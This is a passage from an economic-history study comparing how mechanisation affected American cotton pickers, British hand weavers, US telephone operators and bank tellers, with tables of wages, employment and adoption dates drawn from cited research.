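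Inventors had been trying to build a mechanical picker since 1850, when labour was cheap, but high pay gave companies and planters a reason to finish developing and adopt one. Jerome (2020) finds that planters in the Delta organised to mechanise after the war because so many Black workers had left that labour had become expensive. The shortage that raised pickers' pay in the 1940s therefore helped to eliminate their jobs. Congress also paid for research, and from 1946 government scientists worked with manufacturers to adapt the cotton plant, the gin and farming methods to the new machines, as Heinicke and Grove (2008) recount in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*.

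The machine became cheaper than hand picking at different times in different places. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) compared the full cost of each method, including lost cotton, lower quality and the expense of recruiting and housing pickers. The costs below are in cents per pound of lint at 1960 prices, and the adoption dates come from the 2008 paper.

| | West | Delta states | South-East |
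|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and hand cost, 1949 | 6.9 and 13.1 | 9.4 and 11.8 | 11.1 and 10.7 |
| Machine and hand cost, 1964 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 |
| Year machines passed 10% of the harvest | 1951 | 1953 | 1960 |
| Years from 10% to 90% | 11 | 14 | 9 |

In the West, growers had large flat fields and little rain, and a machine could work about four times as many hours a season as in the South. This spread its purchase price over much more cotton. Delta planters were slower to mechanise, although machine picking was already cheaper than hand picking there in 1949. This was partly because they still needed people for thinning and weeding until good herbicides arrived in the second half of the 1950s. Farmers in the South-East started last but changed fastest, since others had already worked out how to mechanise the whole crop.

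Even International Harvester underestimated demand for mechanical cotton pickers. In 1947 it estimated the total market at 7,113 machines, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. Government experts expected machines to harvest 10% of the Arkansas crop in 1955, but the actual share was 25%. One reason was that cotton yields rose by 74% between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, so a machine gathered more cotton on each pass. A 1938 forecast in *Scientific American* that mechanical picking was 25 to 50 years away was more accurate. In 1963 machines harvested 72% of the crop.

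### Whether workers left or were pushed out

The end of hand picking did pickers little harm if they left for better jobs and machines filled the gap, but it hurt them if machines displaced them. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, modelled the supply of and demand for pickers and attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming (the "pull") and 21% to cheaper machines (the "push"). The historian Donald Holley later used a similar method and got 60% pull and 40% push.

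Grove and Heinicke object that if workers had been leaving faster than growers stopped needing them, growers would have had to raise pickers' pay. Instead, pay per 100 pounds fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the price of cotton did. Invention & Technology argues instead that pay held steady through the 1950s and that there was therefore no large surplus of workers. Both could be right about pay if it stayed roughly level in dollars while other prices rose, but workers would still have been able to buy less with it.

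To separate the causes, Grove and Heinicke used yearly data from the 12 main states where farmers used spindle pickers. They had no count of hours worked, so they measured labour by the amount of cotton picked by hand. In their model, growers' demand for pickers depends on pay, machine costs, cotton prices, yields and government limits on planting. The supply of pickers depends on pay, yields, wages outside farming and the amount of other farm work. The table shows the percentage of the yearly decline in hand picking due to each cause, as estimated in three versions of the analysis.

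| Cause | Main model | Direct estimates without separate supply and demand | Yields affect supply only, as in Peterson and Kislev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machines | 47% | 56–65% | 10% |
| Lower cotton prices | 3% | 9–17% | 4% |
| Higher wages outside farming | 4% | −7% to −4% | 26% |

The columns do not add up to 100%, partly because rising yields left more cotton to pick, which offset some of the decline. The table also leaves out the Soil Bank, a federal programme that paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton in 1956–58 and 1964. Grove and Heinicke's lowest estimate is that it reduced hand-picked cotton by about 14% in the years it operated. They conclude that cheaper machines caused at least half of the decline and that falling demand for pickers mattered more than falling supply.

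The exact shares are unreliable. Machine costs fell as yields rose, so their effects are hard to separate in the model, and the share for machines drops from 47% to 10% when yields are assumed to affect only supply. The negative figures for outside wages would mean that better factory pay kept people in the cotton fields, which is implausible. Grove and Heinicke suspect that the data miss part of the pull. Their main model also implies that cheaper machines, with nothing else changing, would have cut pickers' pay by 30% a year, whereas total compensation fell by about 2.6% a year. The fall in pay is better evidence for the push than any of the shares, because it doesn't depend on the model.

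Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. Peterson and Kislev started in 1930, 18 years before farmers could readily buy a picker, so they had to estimate the cost of machine picking for those years from the charges for harvesting wheat. Their period includes the war, when pay for picking rose steeply and people were leaving for better work. Grove and Heinicke started in 1949, when machines were on sale. The economic historian Gavin Wright had already described the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as a decade of push, which fits the pay figures best.

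Workers' accounts from the later period describe machines pushing them out of jobs. Grove and Heinicke quote a tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, who recalled that people had once picked the whole crop. After the machines came, they picked only the ends of the rows, and then nothing. But planters in the Delta told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. Both accounts could be true of different plantations, since some owners kept their workers on and let numbers fall as people left.

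Not all pickers who lost their work left the South. An earlier study by Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration during the 1950s to the mechanical picker. Research cited by Invention & Technology found that those who went north had, on average, better employment rates and earnings than Black residents born in northern cities. But those who moved tended to have the best prospects. Many others stayed in what became some of the poorest rural areas in the country, and the governments that had paid for research on mechanisation gave displaced pickers almost no help.

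### The last hand pickers

The USDA's figures include cotton that workers "snapped", pulling off the whole boll, as well as cotton they picked.

| Season | Picked by hand | Snapped by hand | Harvested by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| 1960–61 | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1966–67 | 8% | 3% | 89% |
| 1970–71 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

Assuming a worker picked 100 pounds a day, hand-picking took about 108 million days of work for the 1955 crop and fewer than 3 million for the 1970 crop, not counting snapping.

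The minimum wage came too late to explain most of the decline in hand picking, though it may have hastened the end for the remaining pickers. Congress extended it to farm workers in February 1967, which more than doubled pickers' pay to $1 an hour, but machines had harvested 89% of the crop in the season just ending. Holley gave the law a larger role, writing that "the minimum wage killed the demand for hand labor in the Cotton South".

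Cheaper harvesting did not create enough extra work elsewhere in cotton growing to replace the lost picking jobs. In the Delta, picking cost about 12 cents per pound of lint by hand in 1949 and about 6 cents by machine in 1964, while cotton sold for about 38 cents on average over the period. The saving was roughly a sixth of the price, so it could have raised sales only modestly even in a free market. But the government was limiting acreage, cotton was losing customers to synthetic fibres, and the national crop fell from 14.9 million bales in 1948 to 10.1 million in 1970. By then herbicides had also eliminated most of the hoeing that former pickers might have done.

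Hand picking of cotton had disappeared in Louisiana by 1972, when someone who started at 15 in 1948 would have been 39. In 1940 a planter could reasonably have expected it to continue, because it had survived 90 years of attempts to mechanise it and, at 57 cents per 100 pounds, was far cheaper than any machine.

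## Mechanised spinning and hand weavers in Britain

The British industry that bought most of the South's cotton had also automated one step and left the next to people. Machines spun cotton into yarn from the 1770s, but almost all weavers still wove it into cloth by hand for about another fifty years. Unlike enslaved pickers, they were legally free and kept what they earned. Demand for their work grew quickly and at first raised their pay. Their pay then fell by about three-quarters, and much of that drop came before machines could weave cheaply.

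### Cheap yarn and too few weavers

A loom holds one set of threads, the warp, under tension, and a shuttle carries another thread, the weft, across them. A worker at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time. *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904) describes the three machines that replaced the wheel. A worker using the spinning jenny still drew out the fibre by hand, but the machine repeated the movement on many spindles at once. The water frame drew out the fibre between pairs of rollers turning at different speeds. It needed water power but little skill, and it made mostly warp. The mule, which Samuel Crompton completed in 1779, combined the two methods and made finer cotton yarn than British spinners had produced before.

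*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) estimates that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours on the mule of 1780, and 300 hours on a power-assisted mule of about 1795.

Demand for weavers did not rise at once. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a memoir by William Radcliffe, a weaver who became a manufacturer. Radcliffe recalled that the number of looms had, if anything, fallen in the 18 years before about 1788, although people were already spinning on jennies. Demand then boomed. People knocked windows through the walls of barns and cart-houses so that they could use them for looms, and cotton drew weavers away from wool and linen. Some weavers reportedly earned £100 a year in 1790. Those who made muslin, a light cotton cloth, delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts.

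The new yarn lowered the price of existing cloth. It was also fine enough for muslins that competed with Asian imports, which gave weavers new products to make. Cotton goods grew from 6% of Britain's exports by value in 1784–86 to 42% in 1814–16.

### Numbers, pay and power looms

The table combines estimates by the statistician George Henry Wood, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, with figures from parliamentary reports. Pay figures given for a range of years are averages from those reports. There were 12 pence (d) in a shilling (s) and 20 shillings in a pound.

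| Year | Cotton hand weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | No reliable average | A few on trial |
| 1801 | 164,000 | 26s 8d (1797–1804) | Few |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | Few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 14s 7d (1811–18) | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 6s 3d | 55,500 (1829) |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 5s 6d (1832–34) | 100,000 |

The number of hand weavers and their pay both rose until about 1802. One rate for weaving, reported to a parliamentary inquiry in 1808, peaked at £5 in September 1802 and had dropped to £2 5s by March 1808. Not all weavers did well before the peak. In 1793, a diarist at Oldham wrote that weavers of fustian, a coarse cloth, could hardly earn the necessities of life.

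From then until the 1820s, more people wove for less money. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers rose by 30% while weekly pay fell by 59%, so their combined earnings fell from about £184,000 a week to £99,000. A week's pay bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 and little more than 100 in the early 1820s.

The trade collapsed in the 1830s. By Wood's estimates, the number of hand weavers fell to 135,000 in 1839, 53,000 in 1847, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. By 1870 the cotton industry had about 440,000 power looms. Total employment in the industry, including factories, fell from 427,000 in 1831 to 330,000 in 1847, then recovered to 455,000 in 1862. But the first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, helped by children, so few of these jobs went to the men who had lost their work as hand weavers.

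The number of weavers is the least certain figure. Wood's total stays at exactly 240,000 from 1820 to 1831, which suggests that he carried one estimate forward. In a contemporary history, the number was still rising and reached 250,000 in 1834, so the collapse may have begun a few years later than the table implies. The loom count for 1820 may be too high, since an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook put the British total at "not less than ten thousand".

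Employers paid weavers by the piece, so earnings varied widely, and much of the evidence comes from inquiries that weavers had petitioned for. Still, the large fall in pay is well established. The rate for weaving a 24-yard piece of cambric, a fine cloth, fell from 31s 6d in 1800 to 12s in 1820. That rate doesn't depend on hours worked, and weavers seem to have worked longer as rates fell, up to 16 hours a day by the 1830s.

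### Why pay fell before power looms were common

By the mid-1820s a power loom could do at most 7.5 times as much work as a hand loom. Even at that speed, the 2,400 power looms of 1813 would have matched only 18,000 hand weavers, less than a tenth of all hand weavers. Yet by 1813 hand weavers' pay had already fallen by almost half from its level around 1800. In 1819 the cotton spinner John Kennedy still doubted whether power looms saved enough labour to cover their cost. By 1833, however, there were enough power looms to do the work of up to 750,000 hand weavers.

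The number of enslaved people and their price had risen together. The number of hand weavers, however, rose while their pay fell, so more people must have been willing to weave at any given rate of pay.

Weaving was easy to enter because a beginner could quickly learn to make coarse cloth and the equipment cost little. According to Cottontown, a local history site for Blackburn, high pay drew in so many people that competition then forced pay down. Cunningham records that Irish immigrants added to the competition in the west of Scotland. Weavers who worked longer hours to make up for lower rates made things worse by putting more cloth on the market.

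Becoming a small employer was just as easy. A man who could buy some basic equipment and get yarn on credit could hand out work to weavers. Cunningham quotes a witness from the Bolton area who complained in 1808 that newcomers sold cloth below cost and forced established manufacturers to cut wages.

Meanwhile demand was growing more slowly. Imports of raw cotton rose by nearly 320% between 1781 and 1791, but by about 67% in the next decade and 39% in the one after. A rush of new orders can raise weavers' pay while people are still learning the trade and building looms, but when growth slows, the supply of weavers can catch up with demand.

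Easy entry explains only part of the fall. Newcomers have little reason to join a trade that pays less than other unskilled work, so their competition should have stopped lowering weavers' pay at about that level. Judging by national averages that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, a hand weaver in 1806 earned about twice as much as a farm labourer working six days a week. By 1820 the weaver earned at least a fifth less than the labourer, and by 1830 about 40% less. For pay to fall that far, many weavers must have been unable or unwilling to leave.

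Lancashire had no other booming industry to absorb the hand weavers. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and many men disliked the fixed hours and discipline. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that weavers resisted the factories "until poverty broke down all defences".

Weavers' pay dropped suddenly when the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. A weaving family near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52s a week in 1814 but only about 24s in 1817. Chapman doubts that the war explains the weavers' long decline, because wartime taxes and disruption affected other workers too, and the weavers' distress worsened after the peace. The war probably affected the timing of the fall in pay more than its size.

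Weavers also had little power to resist pay cuts. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and organising a strike was a crime. When 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, the authorities sent strikers to gaol. Cunningham adds that the strike ended attempts at state regulation of wages. Legal unions might have slowed the cuts, but they would have struggled to hold up rates among some 200,000 people working mostly at home, with more entering the trade every year.

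### Whether high pay brought the power loom

Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the 1780s, but early models worked badly and had to stop often while someone dressed, or stiffened, the warp threads. In 1803 and 1804, soon after weaving rates had peaked, Radcliffe and his partner patented a way to dress the warp before weaving began.

Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the hand weavers' prosperity helped bring about the machine that replaced them. Cheap yarn led to more hand weaving and higher earnings for weavers. A machine therefore saved more money for each hour of hand weaving it replaced, which made power looms profitable to develop. Firms could profitably use even crude, inexpensive designs, which would not have been the case if hand weaving had been cheap. The power loom then made the weavers' skills less valuable.

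Weavers' pay later fell, and Cunningham finds that cheap hand weaving delayed the power loom, as we would expect from Allen's argument. Similarly, the mechanical cotton picker became worth buying in America after wartime labour shortages raised hand pickers' pay.

Allen has made a similar argument about spinning machines, but the evidence for it is weaker. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, find that hand spinners' pay did not rise during the eighteenth century, so it cannot explain why inventors built the machines. Weavers' pay clearly did rise, and Allen maintains in a reply to them that weavers' wages, relative to the cost of machinery, drove the improvement of the power loom.

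Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on power and choice. They accept that mechanised spinning created well-paid work for weavers, but argue that the power loom did not do the same for anyone else, because machines already did most of the spinning and the industry created few new tasks for people. Even when technology raises demand for labour, they add, workers may gain nothing if they cannot bargain or vote. They also reject the idea that technical progress made the factories' harsh conditions inevitable.

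Allen agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson that the power loom impoverished hand weavers. They disagree about what led to the machine and, by implication, about what could have protected the weavers. Allen's reasoning implies that a union that kept pay at 20s a week would have given manufacturers a stronger reason to buy power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson's reasoning suggests that workers with more power could have claimed a share of what the machines produced. Factory pay gives their view some support, because it stayed at about 10s a week from 1806 to 1820 while productivity rose fast. But the large supply of women and children looking for work could also have held pay down.

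The early fall in pay is harder to fit into Acemoglu and Johnson's account. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of their research, links the weavers' decline to the period when weaving machines "became dominant". But weavers' pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, when factories still employed fewer than one in twenty cotton weavers. The power loom can explain why pay never recovered and why the trade disappeared, but explains much less of the early fall.

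David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, then reversed his view in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress changed his mind, though they have no direct evidence for this. If they are right, he was reacting to a collapse that the power loom had only partly caused.

### The hand spinners

Most of the hand spinners who lost work to machines were women. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand around 1770. The work fitted around farm jobs and childcare and brought in money in months when there was no other work. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of the study, estimates that up to 20% of women and children spun by hand.

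Machines replaced cotton spinners first, then spinners of wool and flax. Cunningham reports that machines were putting the less skilled spinners out of work at Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire in the 1790s. Those who kept their jobs had to spin finer thread, and so do more work for the same money.

There were no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compares descriptions of local work at different dates. In 1834 a government inquiry into poor relief received replies from 1,563 parishes. In 34% of them women had little or irregular work, and in another 14% they had none. Schneider also traces places that the writer Arthur Young surveyed around 1770. Only one of these places reported little or irregular work for women then, but half did in 1834. More than 40% reported spinning in Young's time, and none did in 1834.

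Women had lost other work besides spinning. Humphries and Schneider (2018) note in *Stranded spinsters* that grain farms were also hiring fewer people, so the 1834 replies reflect both changes. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it, so the machines probably caused a large part of the damage.

The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, held that expanding trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners, many of them into weaving. That may be right for Lancashire, where both spinning and weaving work were available, but it is much less plausible for Britain as a whole. Between 1788 and 1820 the number of cotton hand weavers grew by 132,000, and in 1820 spinning factories employed 115,000 people. Together these are far fewer than 700,000, although many hand spinners had worked only part-time and some in wool and flax kept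 their work for longer.

The new jobs were also far from many of the hand spinners, who had lived all over the country. The mills stood beside northern rivers and later in a few industrial towns. Factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but a woman with a family in Suffolk could not easily move to Lancashire for it. Many families came to depend on a man's low wage and on poor relief. Mechanised spinning raised demand for weavers but left many spinners without work for decades.

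### Weavers and cotton pickers compared

Hand weavers and enslaved pickers worked at opposite ends of the cotton trade. Cheaper production and large foreign markets increased demand for both groups' work, but affected its value very differently.

| | Cotton picking, American South | Hand weaving, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Step that machines took over | Ginning | Spinning |
| Growth in cotton | About 46-fold, 1800–1860 | About twelvefold, early 1790s to early 1830s |
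| Output per worker on the manual step | Four to five times as much lint per picking day | Small improvements to hand looms |
| Source of new workers | Mainly births, after the import ban of 1808 | Almost anyone who could get a loom |
| Price of labour | An enslaved man's price nearly tripled | Weekly pay fell by about three-quarters, 1800–1830 |
| Who gained | Slaveholders and mills | Weavers until about 1802, then employers and buyers of cloth |
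| Time until machines took over the manual step | About 150 years | About 50 years |

Free weavers, unlike enslaved pickers, could keep the gains from higher demand for their work. But nothing like the ban on importing enslaved people stopped others from taking up weaving and competing those gains away.

Differences among weavers also suggest that scarcity kept pay up. Around 1840, when the worst-paid weavers earned 5s or 6s a week, government commissioners found that weavers whose work needed unusual skill, or both skill and strength, still earned 20s to 28s. Such work was hard to learn, but power looms were also bad at many fine fabrics, so either could explain the difference. In 1793, before power looms were serious competition for any weavers, Oldham's fustian weavers were already poor while muslin weavers prospered. A shift in fashion towards lighter cloth was hurting the fustian trade,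 but fustian was also the quickest cloth for a newcomer to learn to weave.

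## Telephone operators and bank tellers

Britain's hand weavers had about fifty years between the first spinning machines and the collapse of their trade. The number of American telephone operators peaked around 1930, also about fifty years after the first exchange opened in 1878. The number of bank tellers peaked around 2010, about forty years after the first American cash machine. In both jobs, machines did part of the service and paid workers did the rest.

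### Connecting calls by hand

A telephone line carries a conversation without human help, but until the 1920s a person had to connect almost every American call. Up to 10,000 lines ran to a switchboard at each local exchange. An operator asked the caller for a number and joined the two lines by plugging a wire into the right socket. If the other line belonged to a different exchange, at least one more operator had to help.

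A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers, about 50 million for 10,000, and more than a billion for 45,000. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) describes how this growth strained manual switching at AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone system. In large cities, operators had to learn more switchboard positions and each call passed through more operators, so the switchboard became the bottleneck.

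The formula exaggerates the extra work, because most pairs of subscribers never call each other. According to the US Census of Electrical Industries, the number of telephones grew almost fivefold between 1902 and 1917, while the number of calls grew a little over fourfold and the industry's workforce just over threefold. Nationally, the industry needed fewer workers per call as it grew, although large cities may have needed more. Most of the growth in demand for operators came from people making more calls.

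| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Share who were white, American-born women aged 16–25 | Operators at other employers | AT&T telephones with dials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 72% | 2,400 | None |
| 1920 | 134,600 | 69% | 5,700 | Very few |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 59% | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 28% | 41,200 | 60% |

Dial telephones let callers make local calls without an operator, using switching machinery at the exchange. AT&T converted almost a third of its telephones to dial during the 1920s, yet the number of operators in the industry rose by 35%. Growth in calls created more operator jobs than the machines removed. In the 1930s it no longer did, partly because the Depression cut telephone use.

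### Why AT&T took so long

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in June 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) explain the delay by describing call switching as an *integral task*, one so closely tied to a firm's other activities that the firm has to change many of them before automating the task.

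AT&T had built its whole service around operators. They helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote billing tickets. To replace them, the company needed new telephones, directories and numbering plans, approval from regulators, and customers who knew how to dial. Callers had been asking for exchanges by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name. Preparing one exchange took two or three years, although the final switchover took only minutes.

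Such ties can keep a company from adopting a cheap machine, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten activities depend on the switchboard, and mechanical switching saves $2 a month in each. But each was designed around an operator and loses $3 a month in efficiency without one. Replacing the operators then costs the company a net $10 a month, even if the machine is free. If the company redesigns all ten activities to suit the machine, it saves $20 a month, which may or may not justify the cost of the redesign.

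City size explains much of the later delay. Mechanical switching paid off first in large cities, where manual service was most complicated. By 1940, 86% of the 100 largest American cities had at least one dial exchange, compared with 40% of the 500 largest. Feigenbaum and Gross found that population explained far more about which cities had changed over than any other characteristic they tested. They found no sign that AT&T automated sooner where more young women already had jobs. By contrast, high pay helped bring about the mechanical cotton picker and the power loom. At AT&T, growth in calls created jobs for operators and also gave the company its reason to replace them.

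Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the delay wasn't due to a lack of competition, even though AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited the company's return on capital in a way that rewarded investment in equipment, because AT&T could use the expense to justify higher charges. Britain and Australia, where government postal services ran the telephones, had similar delays. For the first thirty years, it is harder to tell whether the delay came from the integral task or simply from the early machines being no cheaper or better than operators. Only a handful of AT&T's small competitors adopted those machines.

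Demirer and colleagues describe chains of steps in which a machine takes over a task because it already does the neighbouring ones. The integral task has the opposite effect. Operators kept their work for longer because so many neighbouring tasks were designed around a human at the switchboard. Once AT&T had redesigned those tasks, a city could lose most of its local operators overnight.

### What happened to the operators

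Similar towns switched to dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, got it in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such differences to measure how the switch affected jobs. They compared about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by the 1940 census, and allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes.

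After a city's changeover, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city. AT&T hired mainly from this group and employed no Black operators until after 1940. As many as 40% of operators left each year, so each lost job would have employed several women, on average, over a decade.

The two economists wanted to find out what happened to women who were already operators. Many had married and changed their names between censuses, so the economists used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They then compared these operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

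Operators whose city had changed over to dial service were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, about a third below the usual rate of staying in the job. Those over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of all ages who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Few found other jobs at the telephone company or on private switchboards. A 1933 government report covers 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after they were displaced, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

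Young women who reached working age after the changeover did better, and were as likely to have a job as those in cities that still had manual exchanges. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or took restaurant jobs that paid less. The wage data are limited, but they show no general fall in young women's pay. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand for workers.

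This is good news about how labour markets adjust, but it barely supports the inference from cotton. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross find that the new jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls or from tasks that complemented the new switches. Employers seem to have found new uses for workers who were suddenly easier to hire, rather than needing more people for the steps the machines did not do.

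Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more experience. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young, white, American-born women operating switchboards in the telephone industry fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators in the industry rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Much of that rise probably came from the same women growing older in an industry that had almost stopped hiring, rather than from growing demand for experienced workers.

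### Cash machines and new bank branches

Banks installed the first American cash machine in 1969, and the country had about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, which reposts an essay by David Oks, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller.

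Even so, the number of tellers did not fall. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons. First, the machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Second, tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services.

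The figures in Bessen's first reason imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7% rather than grew, because there were 43% more branches but 35% fewer tellers in each. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number of tellers level. econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports a small rise for the whole country, from 500,000 tellers in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000. The American population grew by about a fifth in those years, so there were fewer tellers per customer.

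The rise looks even weaker against the earlier trend. The Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan, reports just under 300,000 tellers in 1970. Their number therefore grew by about 3.5% a year from then until 1985, while cash machines were still fairly rare, but by only 0.3% a year as the machines spread across the country. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but the slowdown is large.

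### Whether deregulation opened the branches

American law had long restricted where banks could open branches. Many states relaxed their limits in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1994 Congress passed a law letting banks open branches across state lines. Banks might therefore have opened the new branches even without the cash machine.

Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a 2026 opinion column, answers this objection by arguing that cash machines led banks to press for interstate banking. That may explain part of the timing, but banks had other reasons to want larger territories, and states began to loosen their rules when there were few machines. The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional arm of the US central bank, describes nearly half a century of branch growth before the recent decline, so the growth began too early for cash machines or the 1994 law to have started it.

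Bessen's urban figures show how much the answer matters. The table sets the numbers of branches and tellers in 1988 to 100 and is based on the assumption that cash machines caused the whole fall in tellers per branch.

| Urban banks in 2004 | Branches | Tellers per branch | All tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 143 | 13 | 93 |
| Without cash machines, if they caused all the branch growth | 100 | 20 | 100 |
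| Without cash machines, if they caused none of it | 143 | 20 | 143 |

In the case most favourable to Bessen, cash machines left teller employment slightly lower than it would otherwise have been. That small loss could become a small gain if branches would have needed fewer tellers anyway, for instance because the new ones were smaller. If deregulation and a growing economy caused all the new branches, the machines eliminated about a third of the teller jobs that would otherwise have existed. It is therefore safer to say that the increase in branches offset most of the job losses. The figures do not support the popular claim that cash machines clearly raised demand for tellers.

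### After customers stopped needing a branch

Online banking spread for years with little visible effect on the number of bank branches. The Federal Reserve (2018) reports that the share of American households using it rose from 4% in 1995 to over 70% in 2016. Yet there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, which presented tellers as a job that had survived automation.

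That reading was already out of date. By the Richmond Fed's count, the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000. Teller employment fell faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an official job profile updated in August 2026, gives the latest figure.

| Year | Bank tellers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 | Ford School |
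| 1985 | 500,000 | econlife |
| 2002 | 527,000 | econlife |
| 2010 | About 600,000 | Ford School |
| 2018 | 472,000 | Brookings |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

These counts probably come from different surveys. Brookings, for example, describes its 2018 figure as more than 10% above the 2000 level, which is hard to reconcile with 527,000 tellers in 2002. But differences in counting could not plausibly explain a fall of more than 40% since 2010.

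Oks blames the smartphone. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks but still brought many customers to the bank. A phone let them pay bills, move money and deposit a cheque by photographing it, without going anywhere. A 2003 law had made deposits by photograph practical, and the timing fits, since Apple released the first iPhone in 2007. But mergers were also reducing the number of banks, and merged banks often close branches near each other. Adams and Sherlund, in *Where's the Branch?*, find that 19% of branches disappeared between 2014 and 2024, while the average distance to the nearest one rose by at most 0.28 miles, so many of the closed branches must have had another nearby.

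Branch closures explain only about half of the lost teller jobs. The number of branches fell by about 22% and the number of tellers by 43%, so the average branch lost more than a quarter of its tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects branches to keep needing fewer tellers, as video links let one teller serve customers at several branches and better cash machines take over tasks such as issuing debit cards.

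The decline also casts doubt on Bessen's second reason, the move to selling and advice. If that work had become valuable enough, banks would have kept their tellers as cash handling shrank. The official profile still describes a job of routine transactions, in which tellers mention the bank's products and refer interested customers to someone else. Tellers' median pay in 2025 was $43,030, about 16% below the median for all workers. Some former tellers may have moved into better-paid sales jobs at the same banks, but that would not mean more demand for tellers.

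### The two jobs against the checklist

In the table, the machine for operators is the telephone network, and the task left to people is connecting calls. For tellers, the machine is the cash machine, and the task left to people is serving customers at the counter.

| Condition | Telephone operators | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers responded | Yes, calls grew more than fourfold between 1902 and 1917 | Banks opened 43% more urban branches, but partly for other reasons |
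| Work on the remaining task grew | Yes, about 2.5 times as many operators in 1930 as in 1910 | Slightly at most while cash machines spread |
| The remaining task was hard to automate | Yes, until AT&T had redesigned the service around dials | Only while customers came to the branch |
| Few newcomers could do it | No, though AT&T hired from a narrow group | No, a high-school diploma and short training are enough |
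| Workers shared the gain | Partly, with better pay than factory work | Little sign of it in current pay |
| Time before the decline | About 50 years from the first exchange | About 40 years from the first cash machine |

Telephone operators match cotton pickers more closely than bank tellers do. Every extra call needed an operator to connect it, just as every extra pound of cotton had to be picked by hand, and demand for operators grew until machines could connect calls. A young woman who became an operator in 1910 could expect at least twenty years of growing national demand, but far fewer if her city switched to automatic exchanges early.

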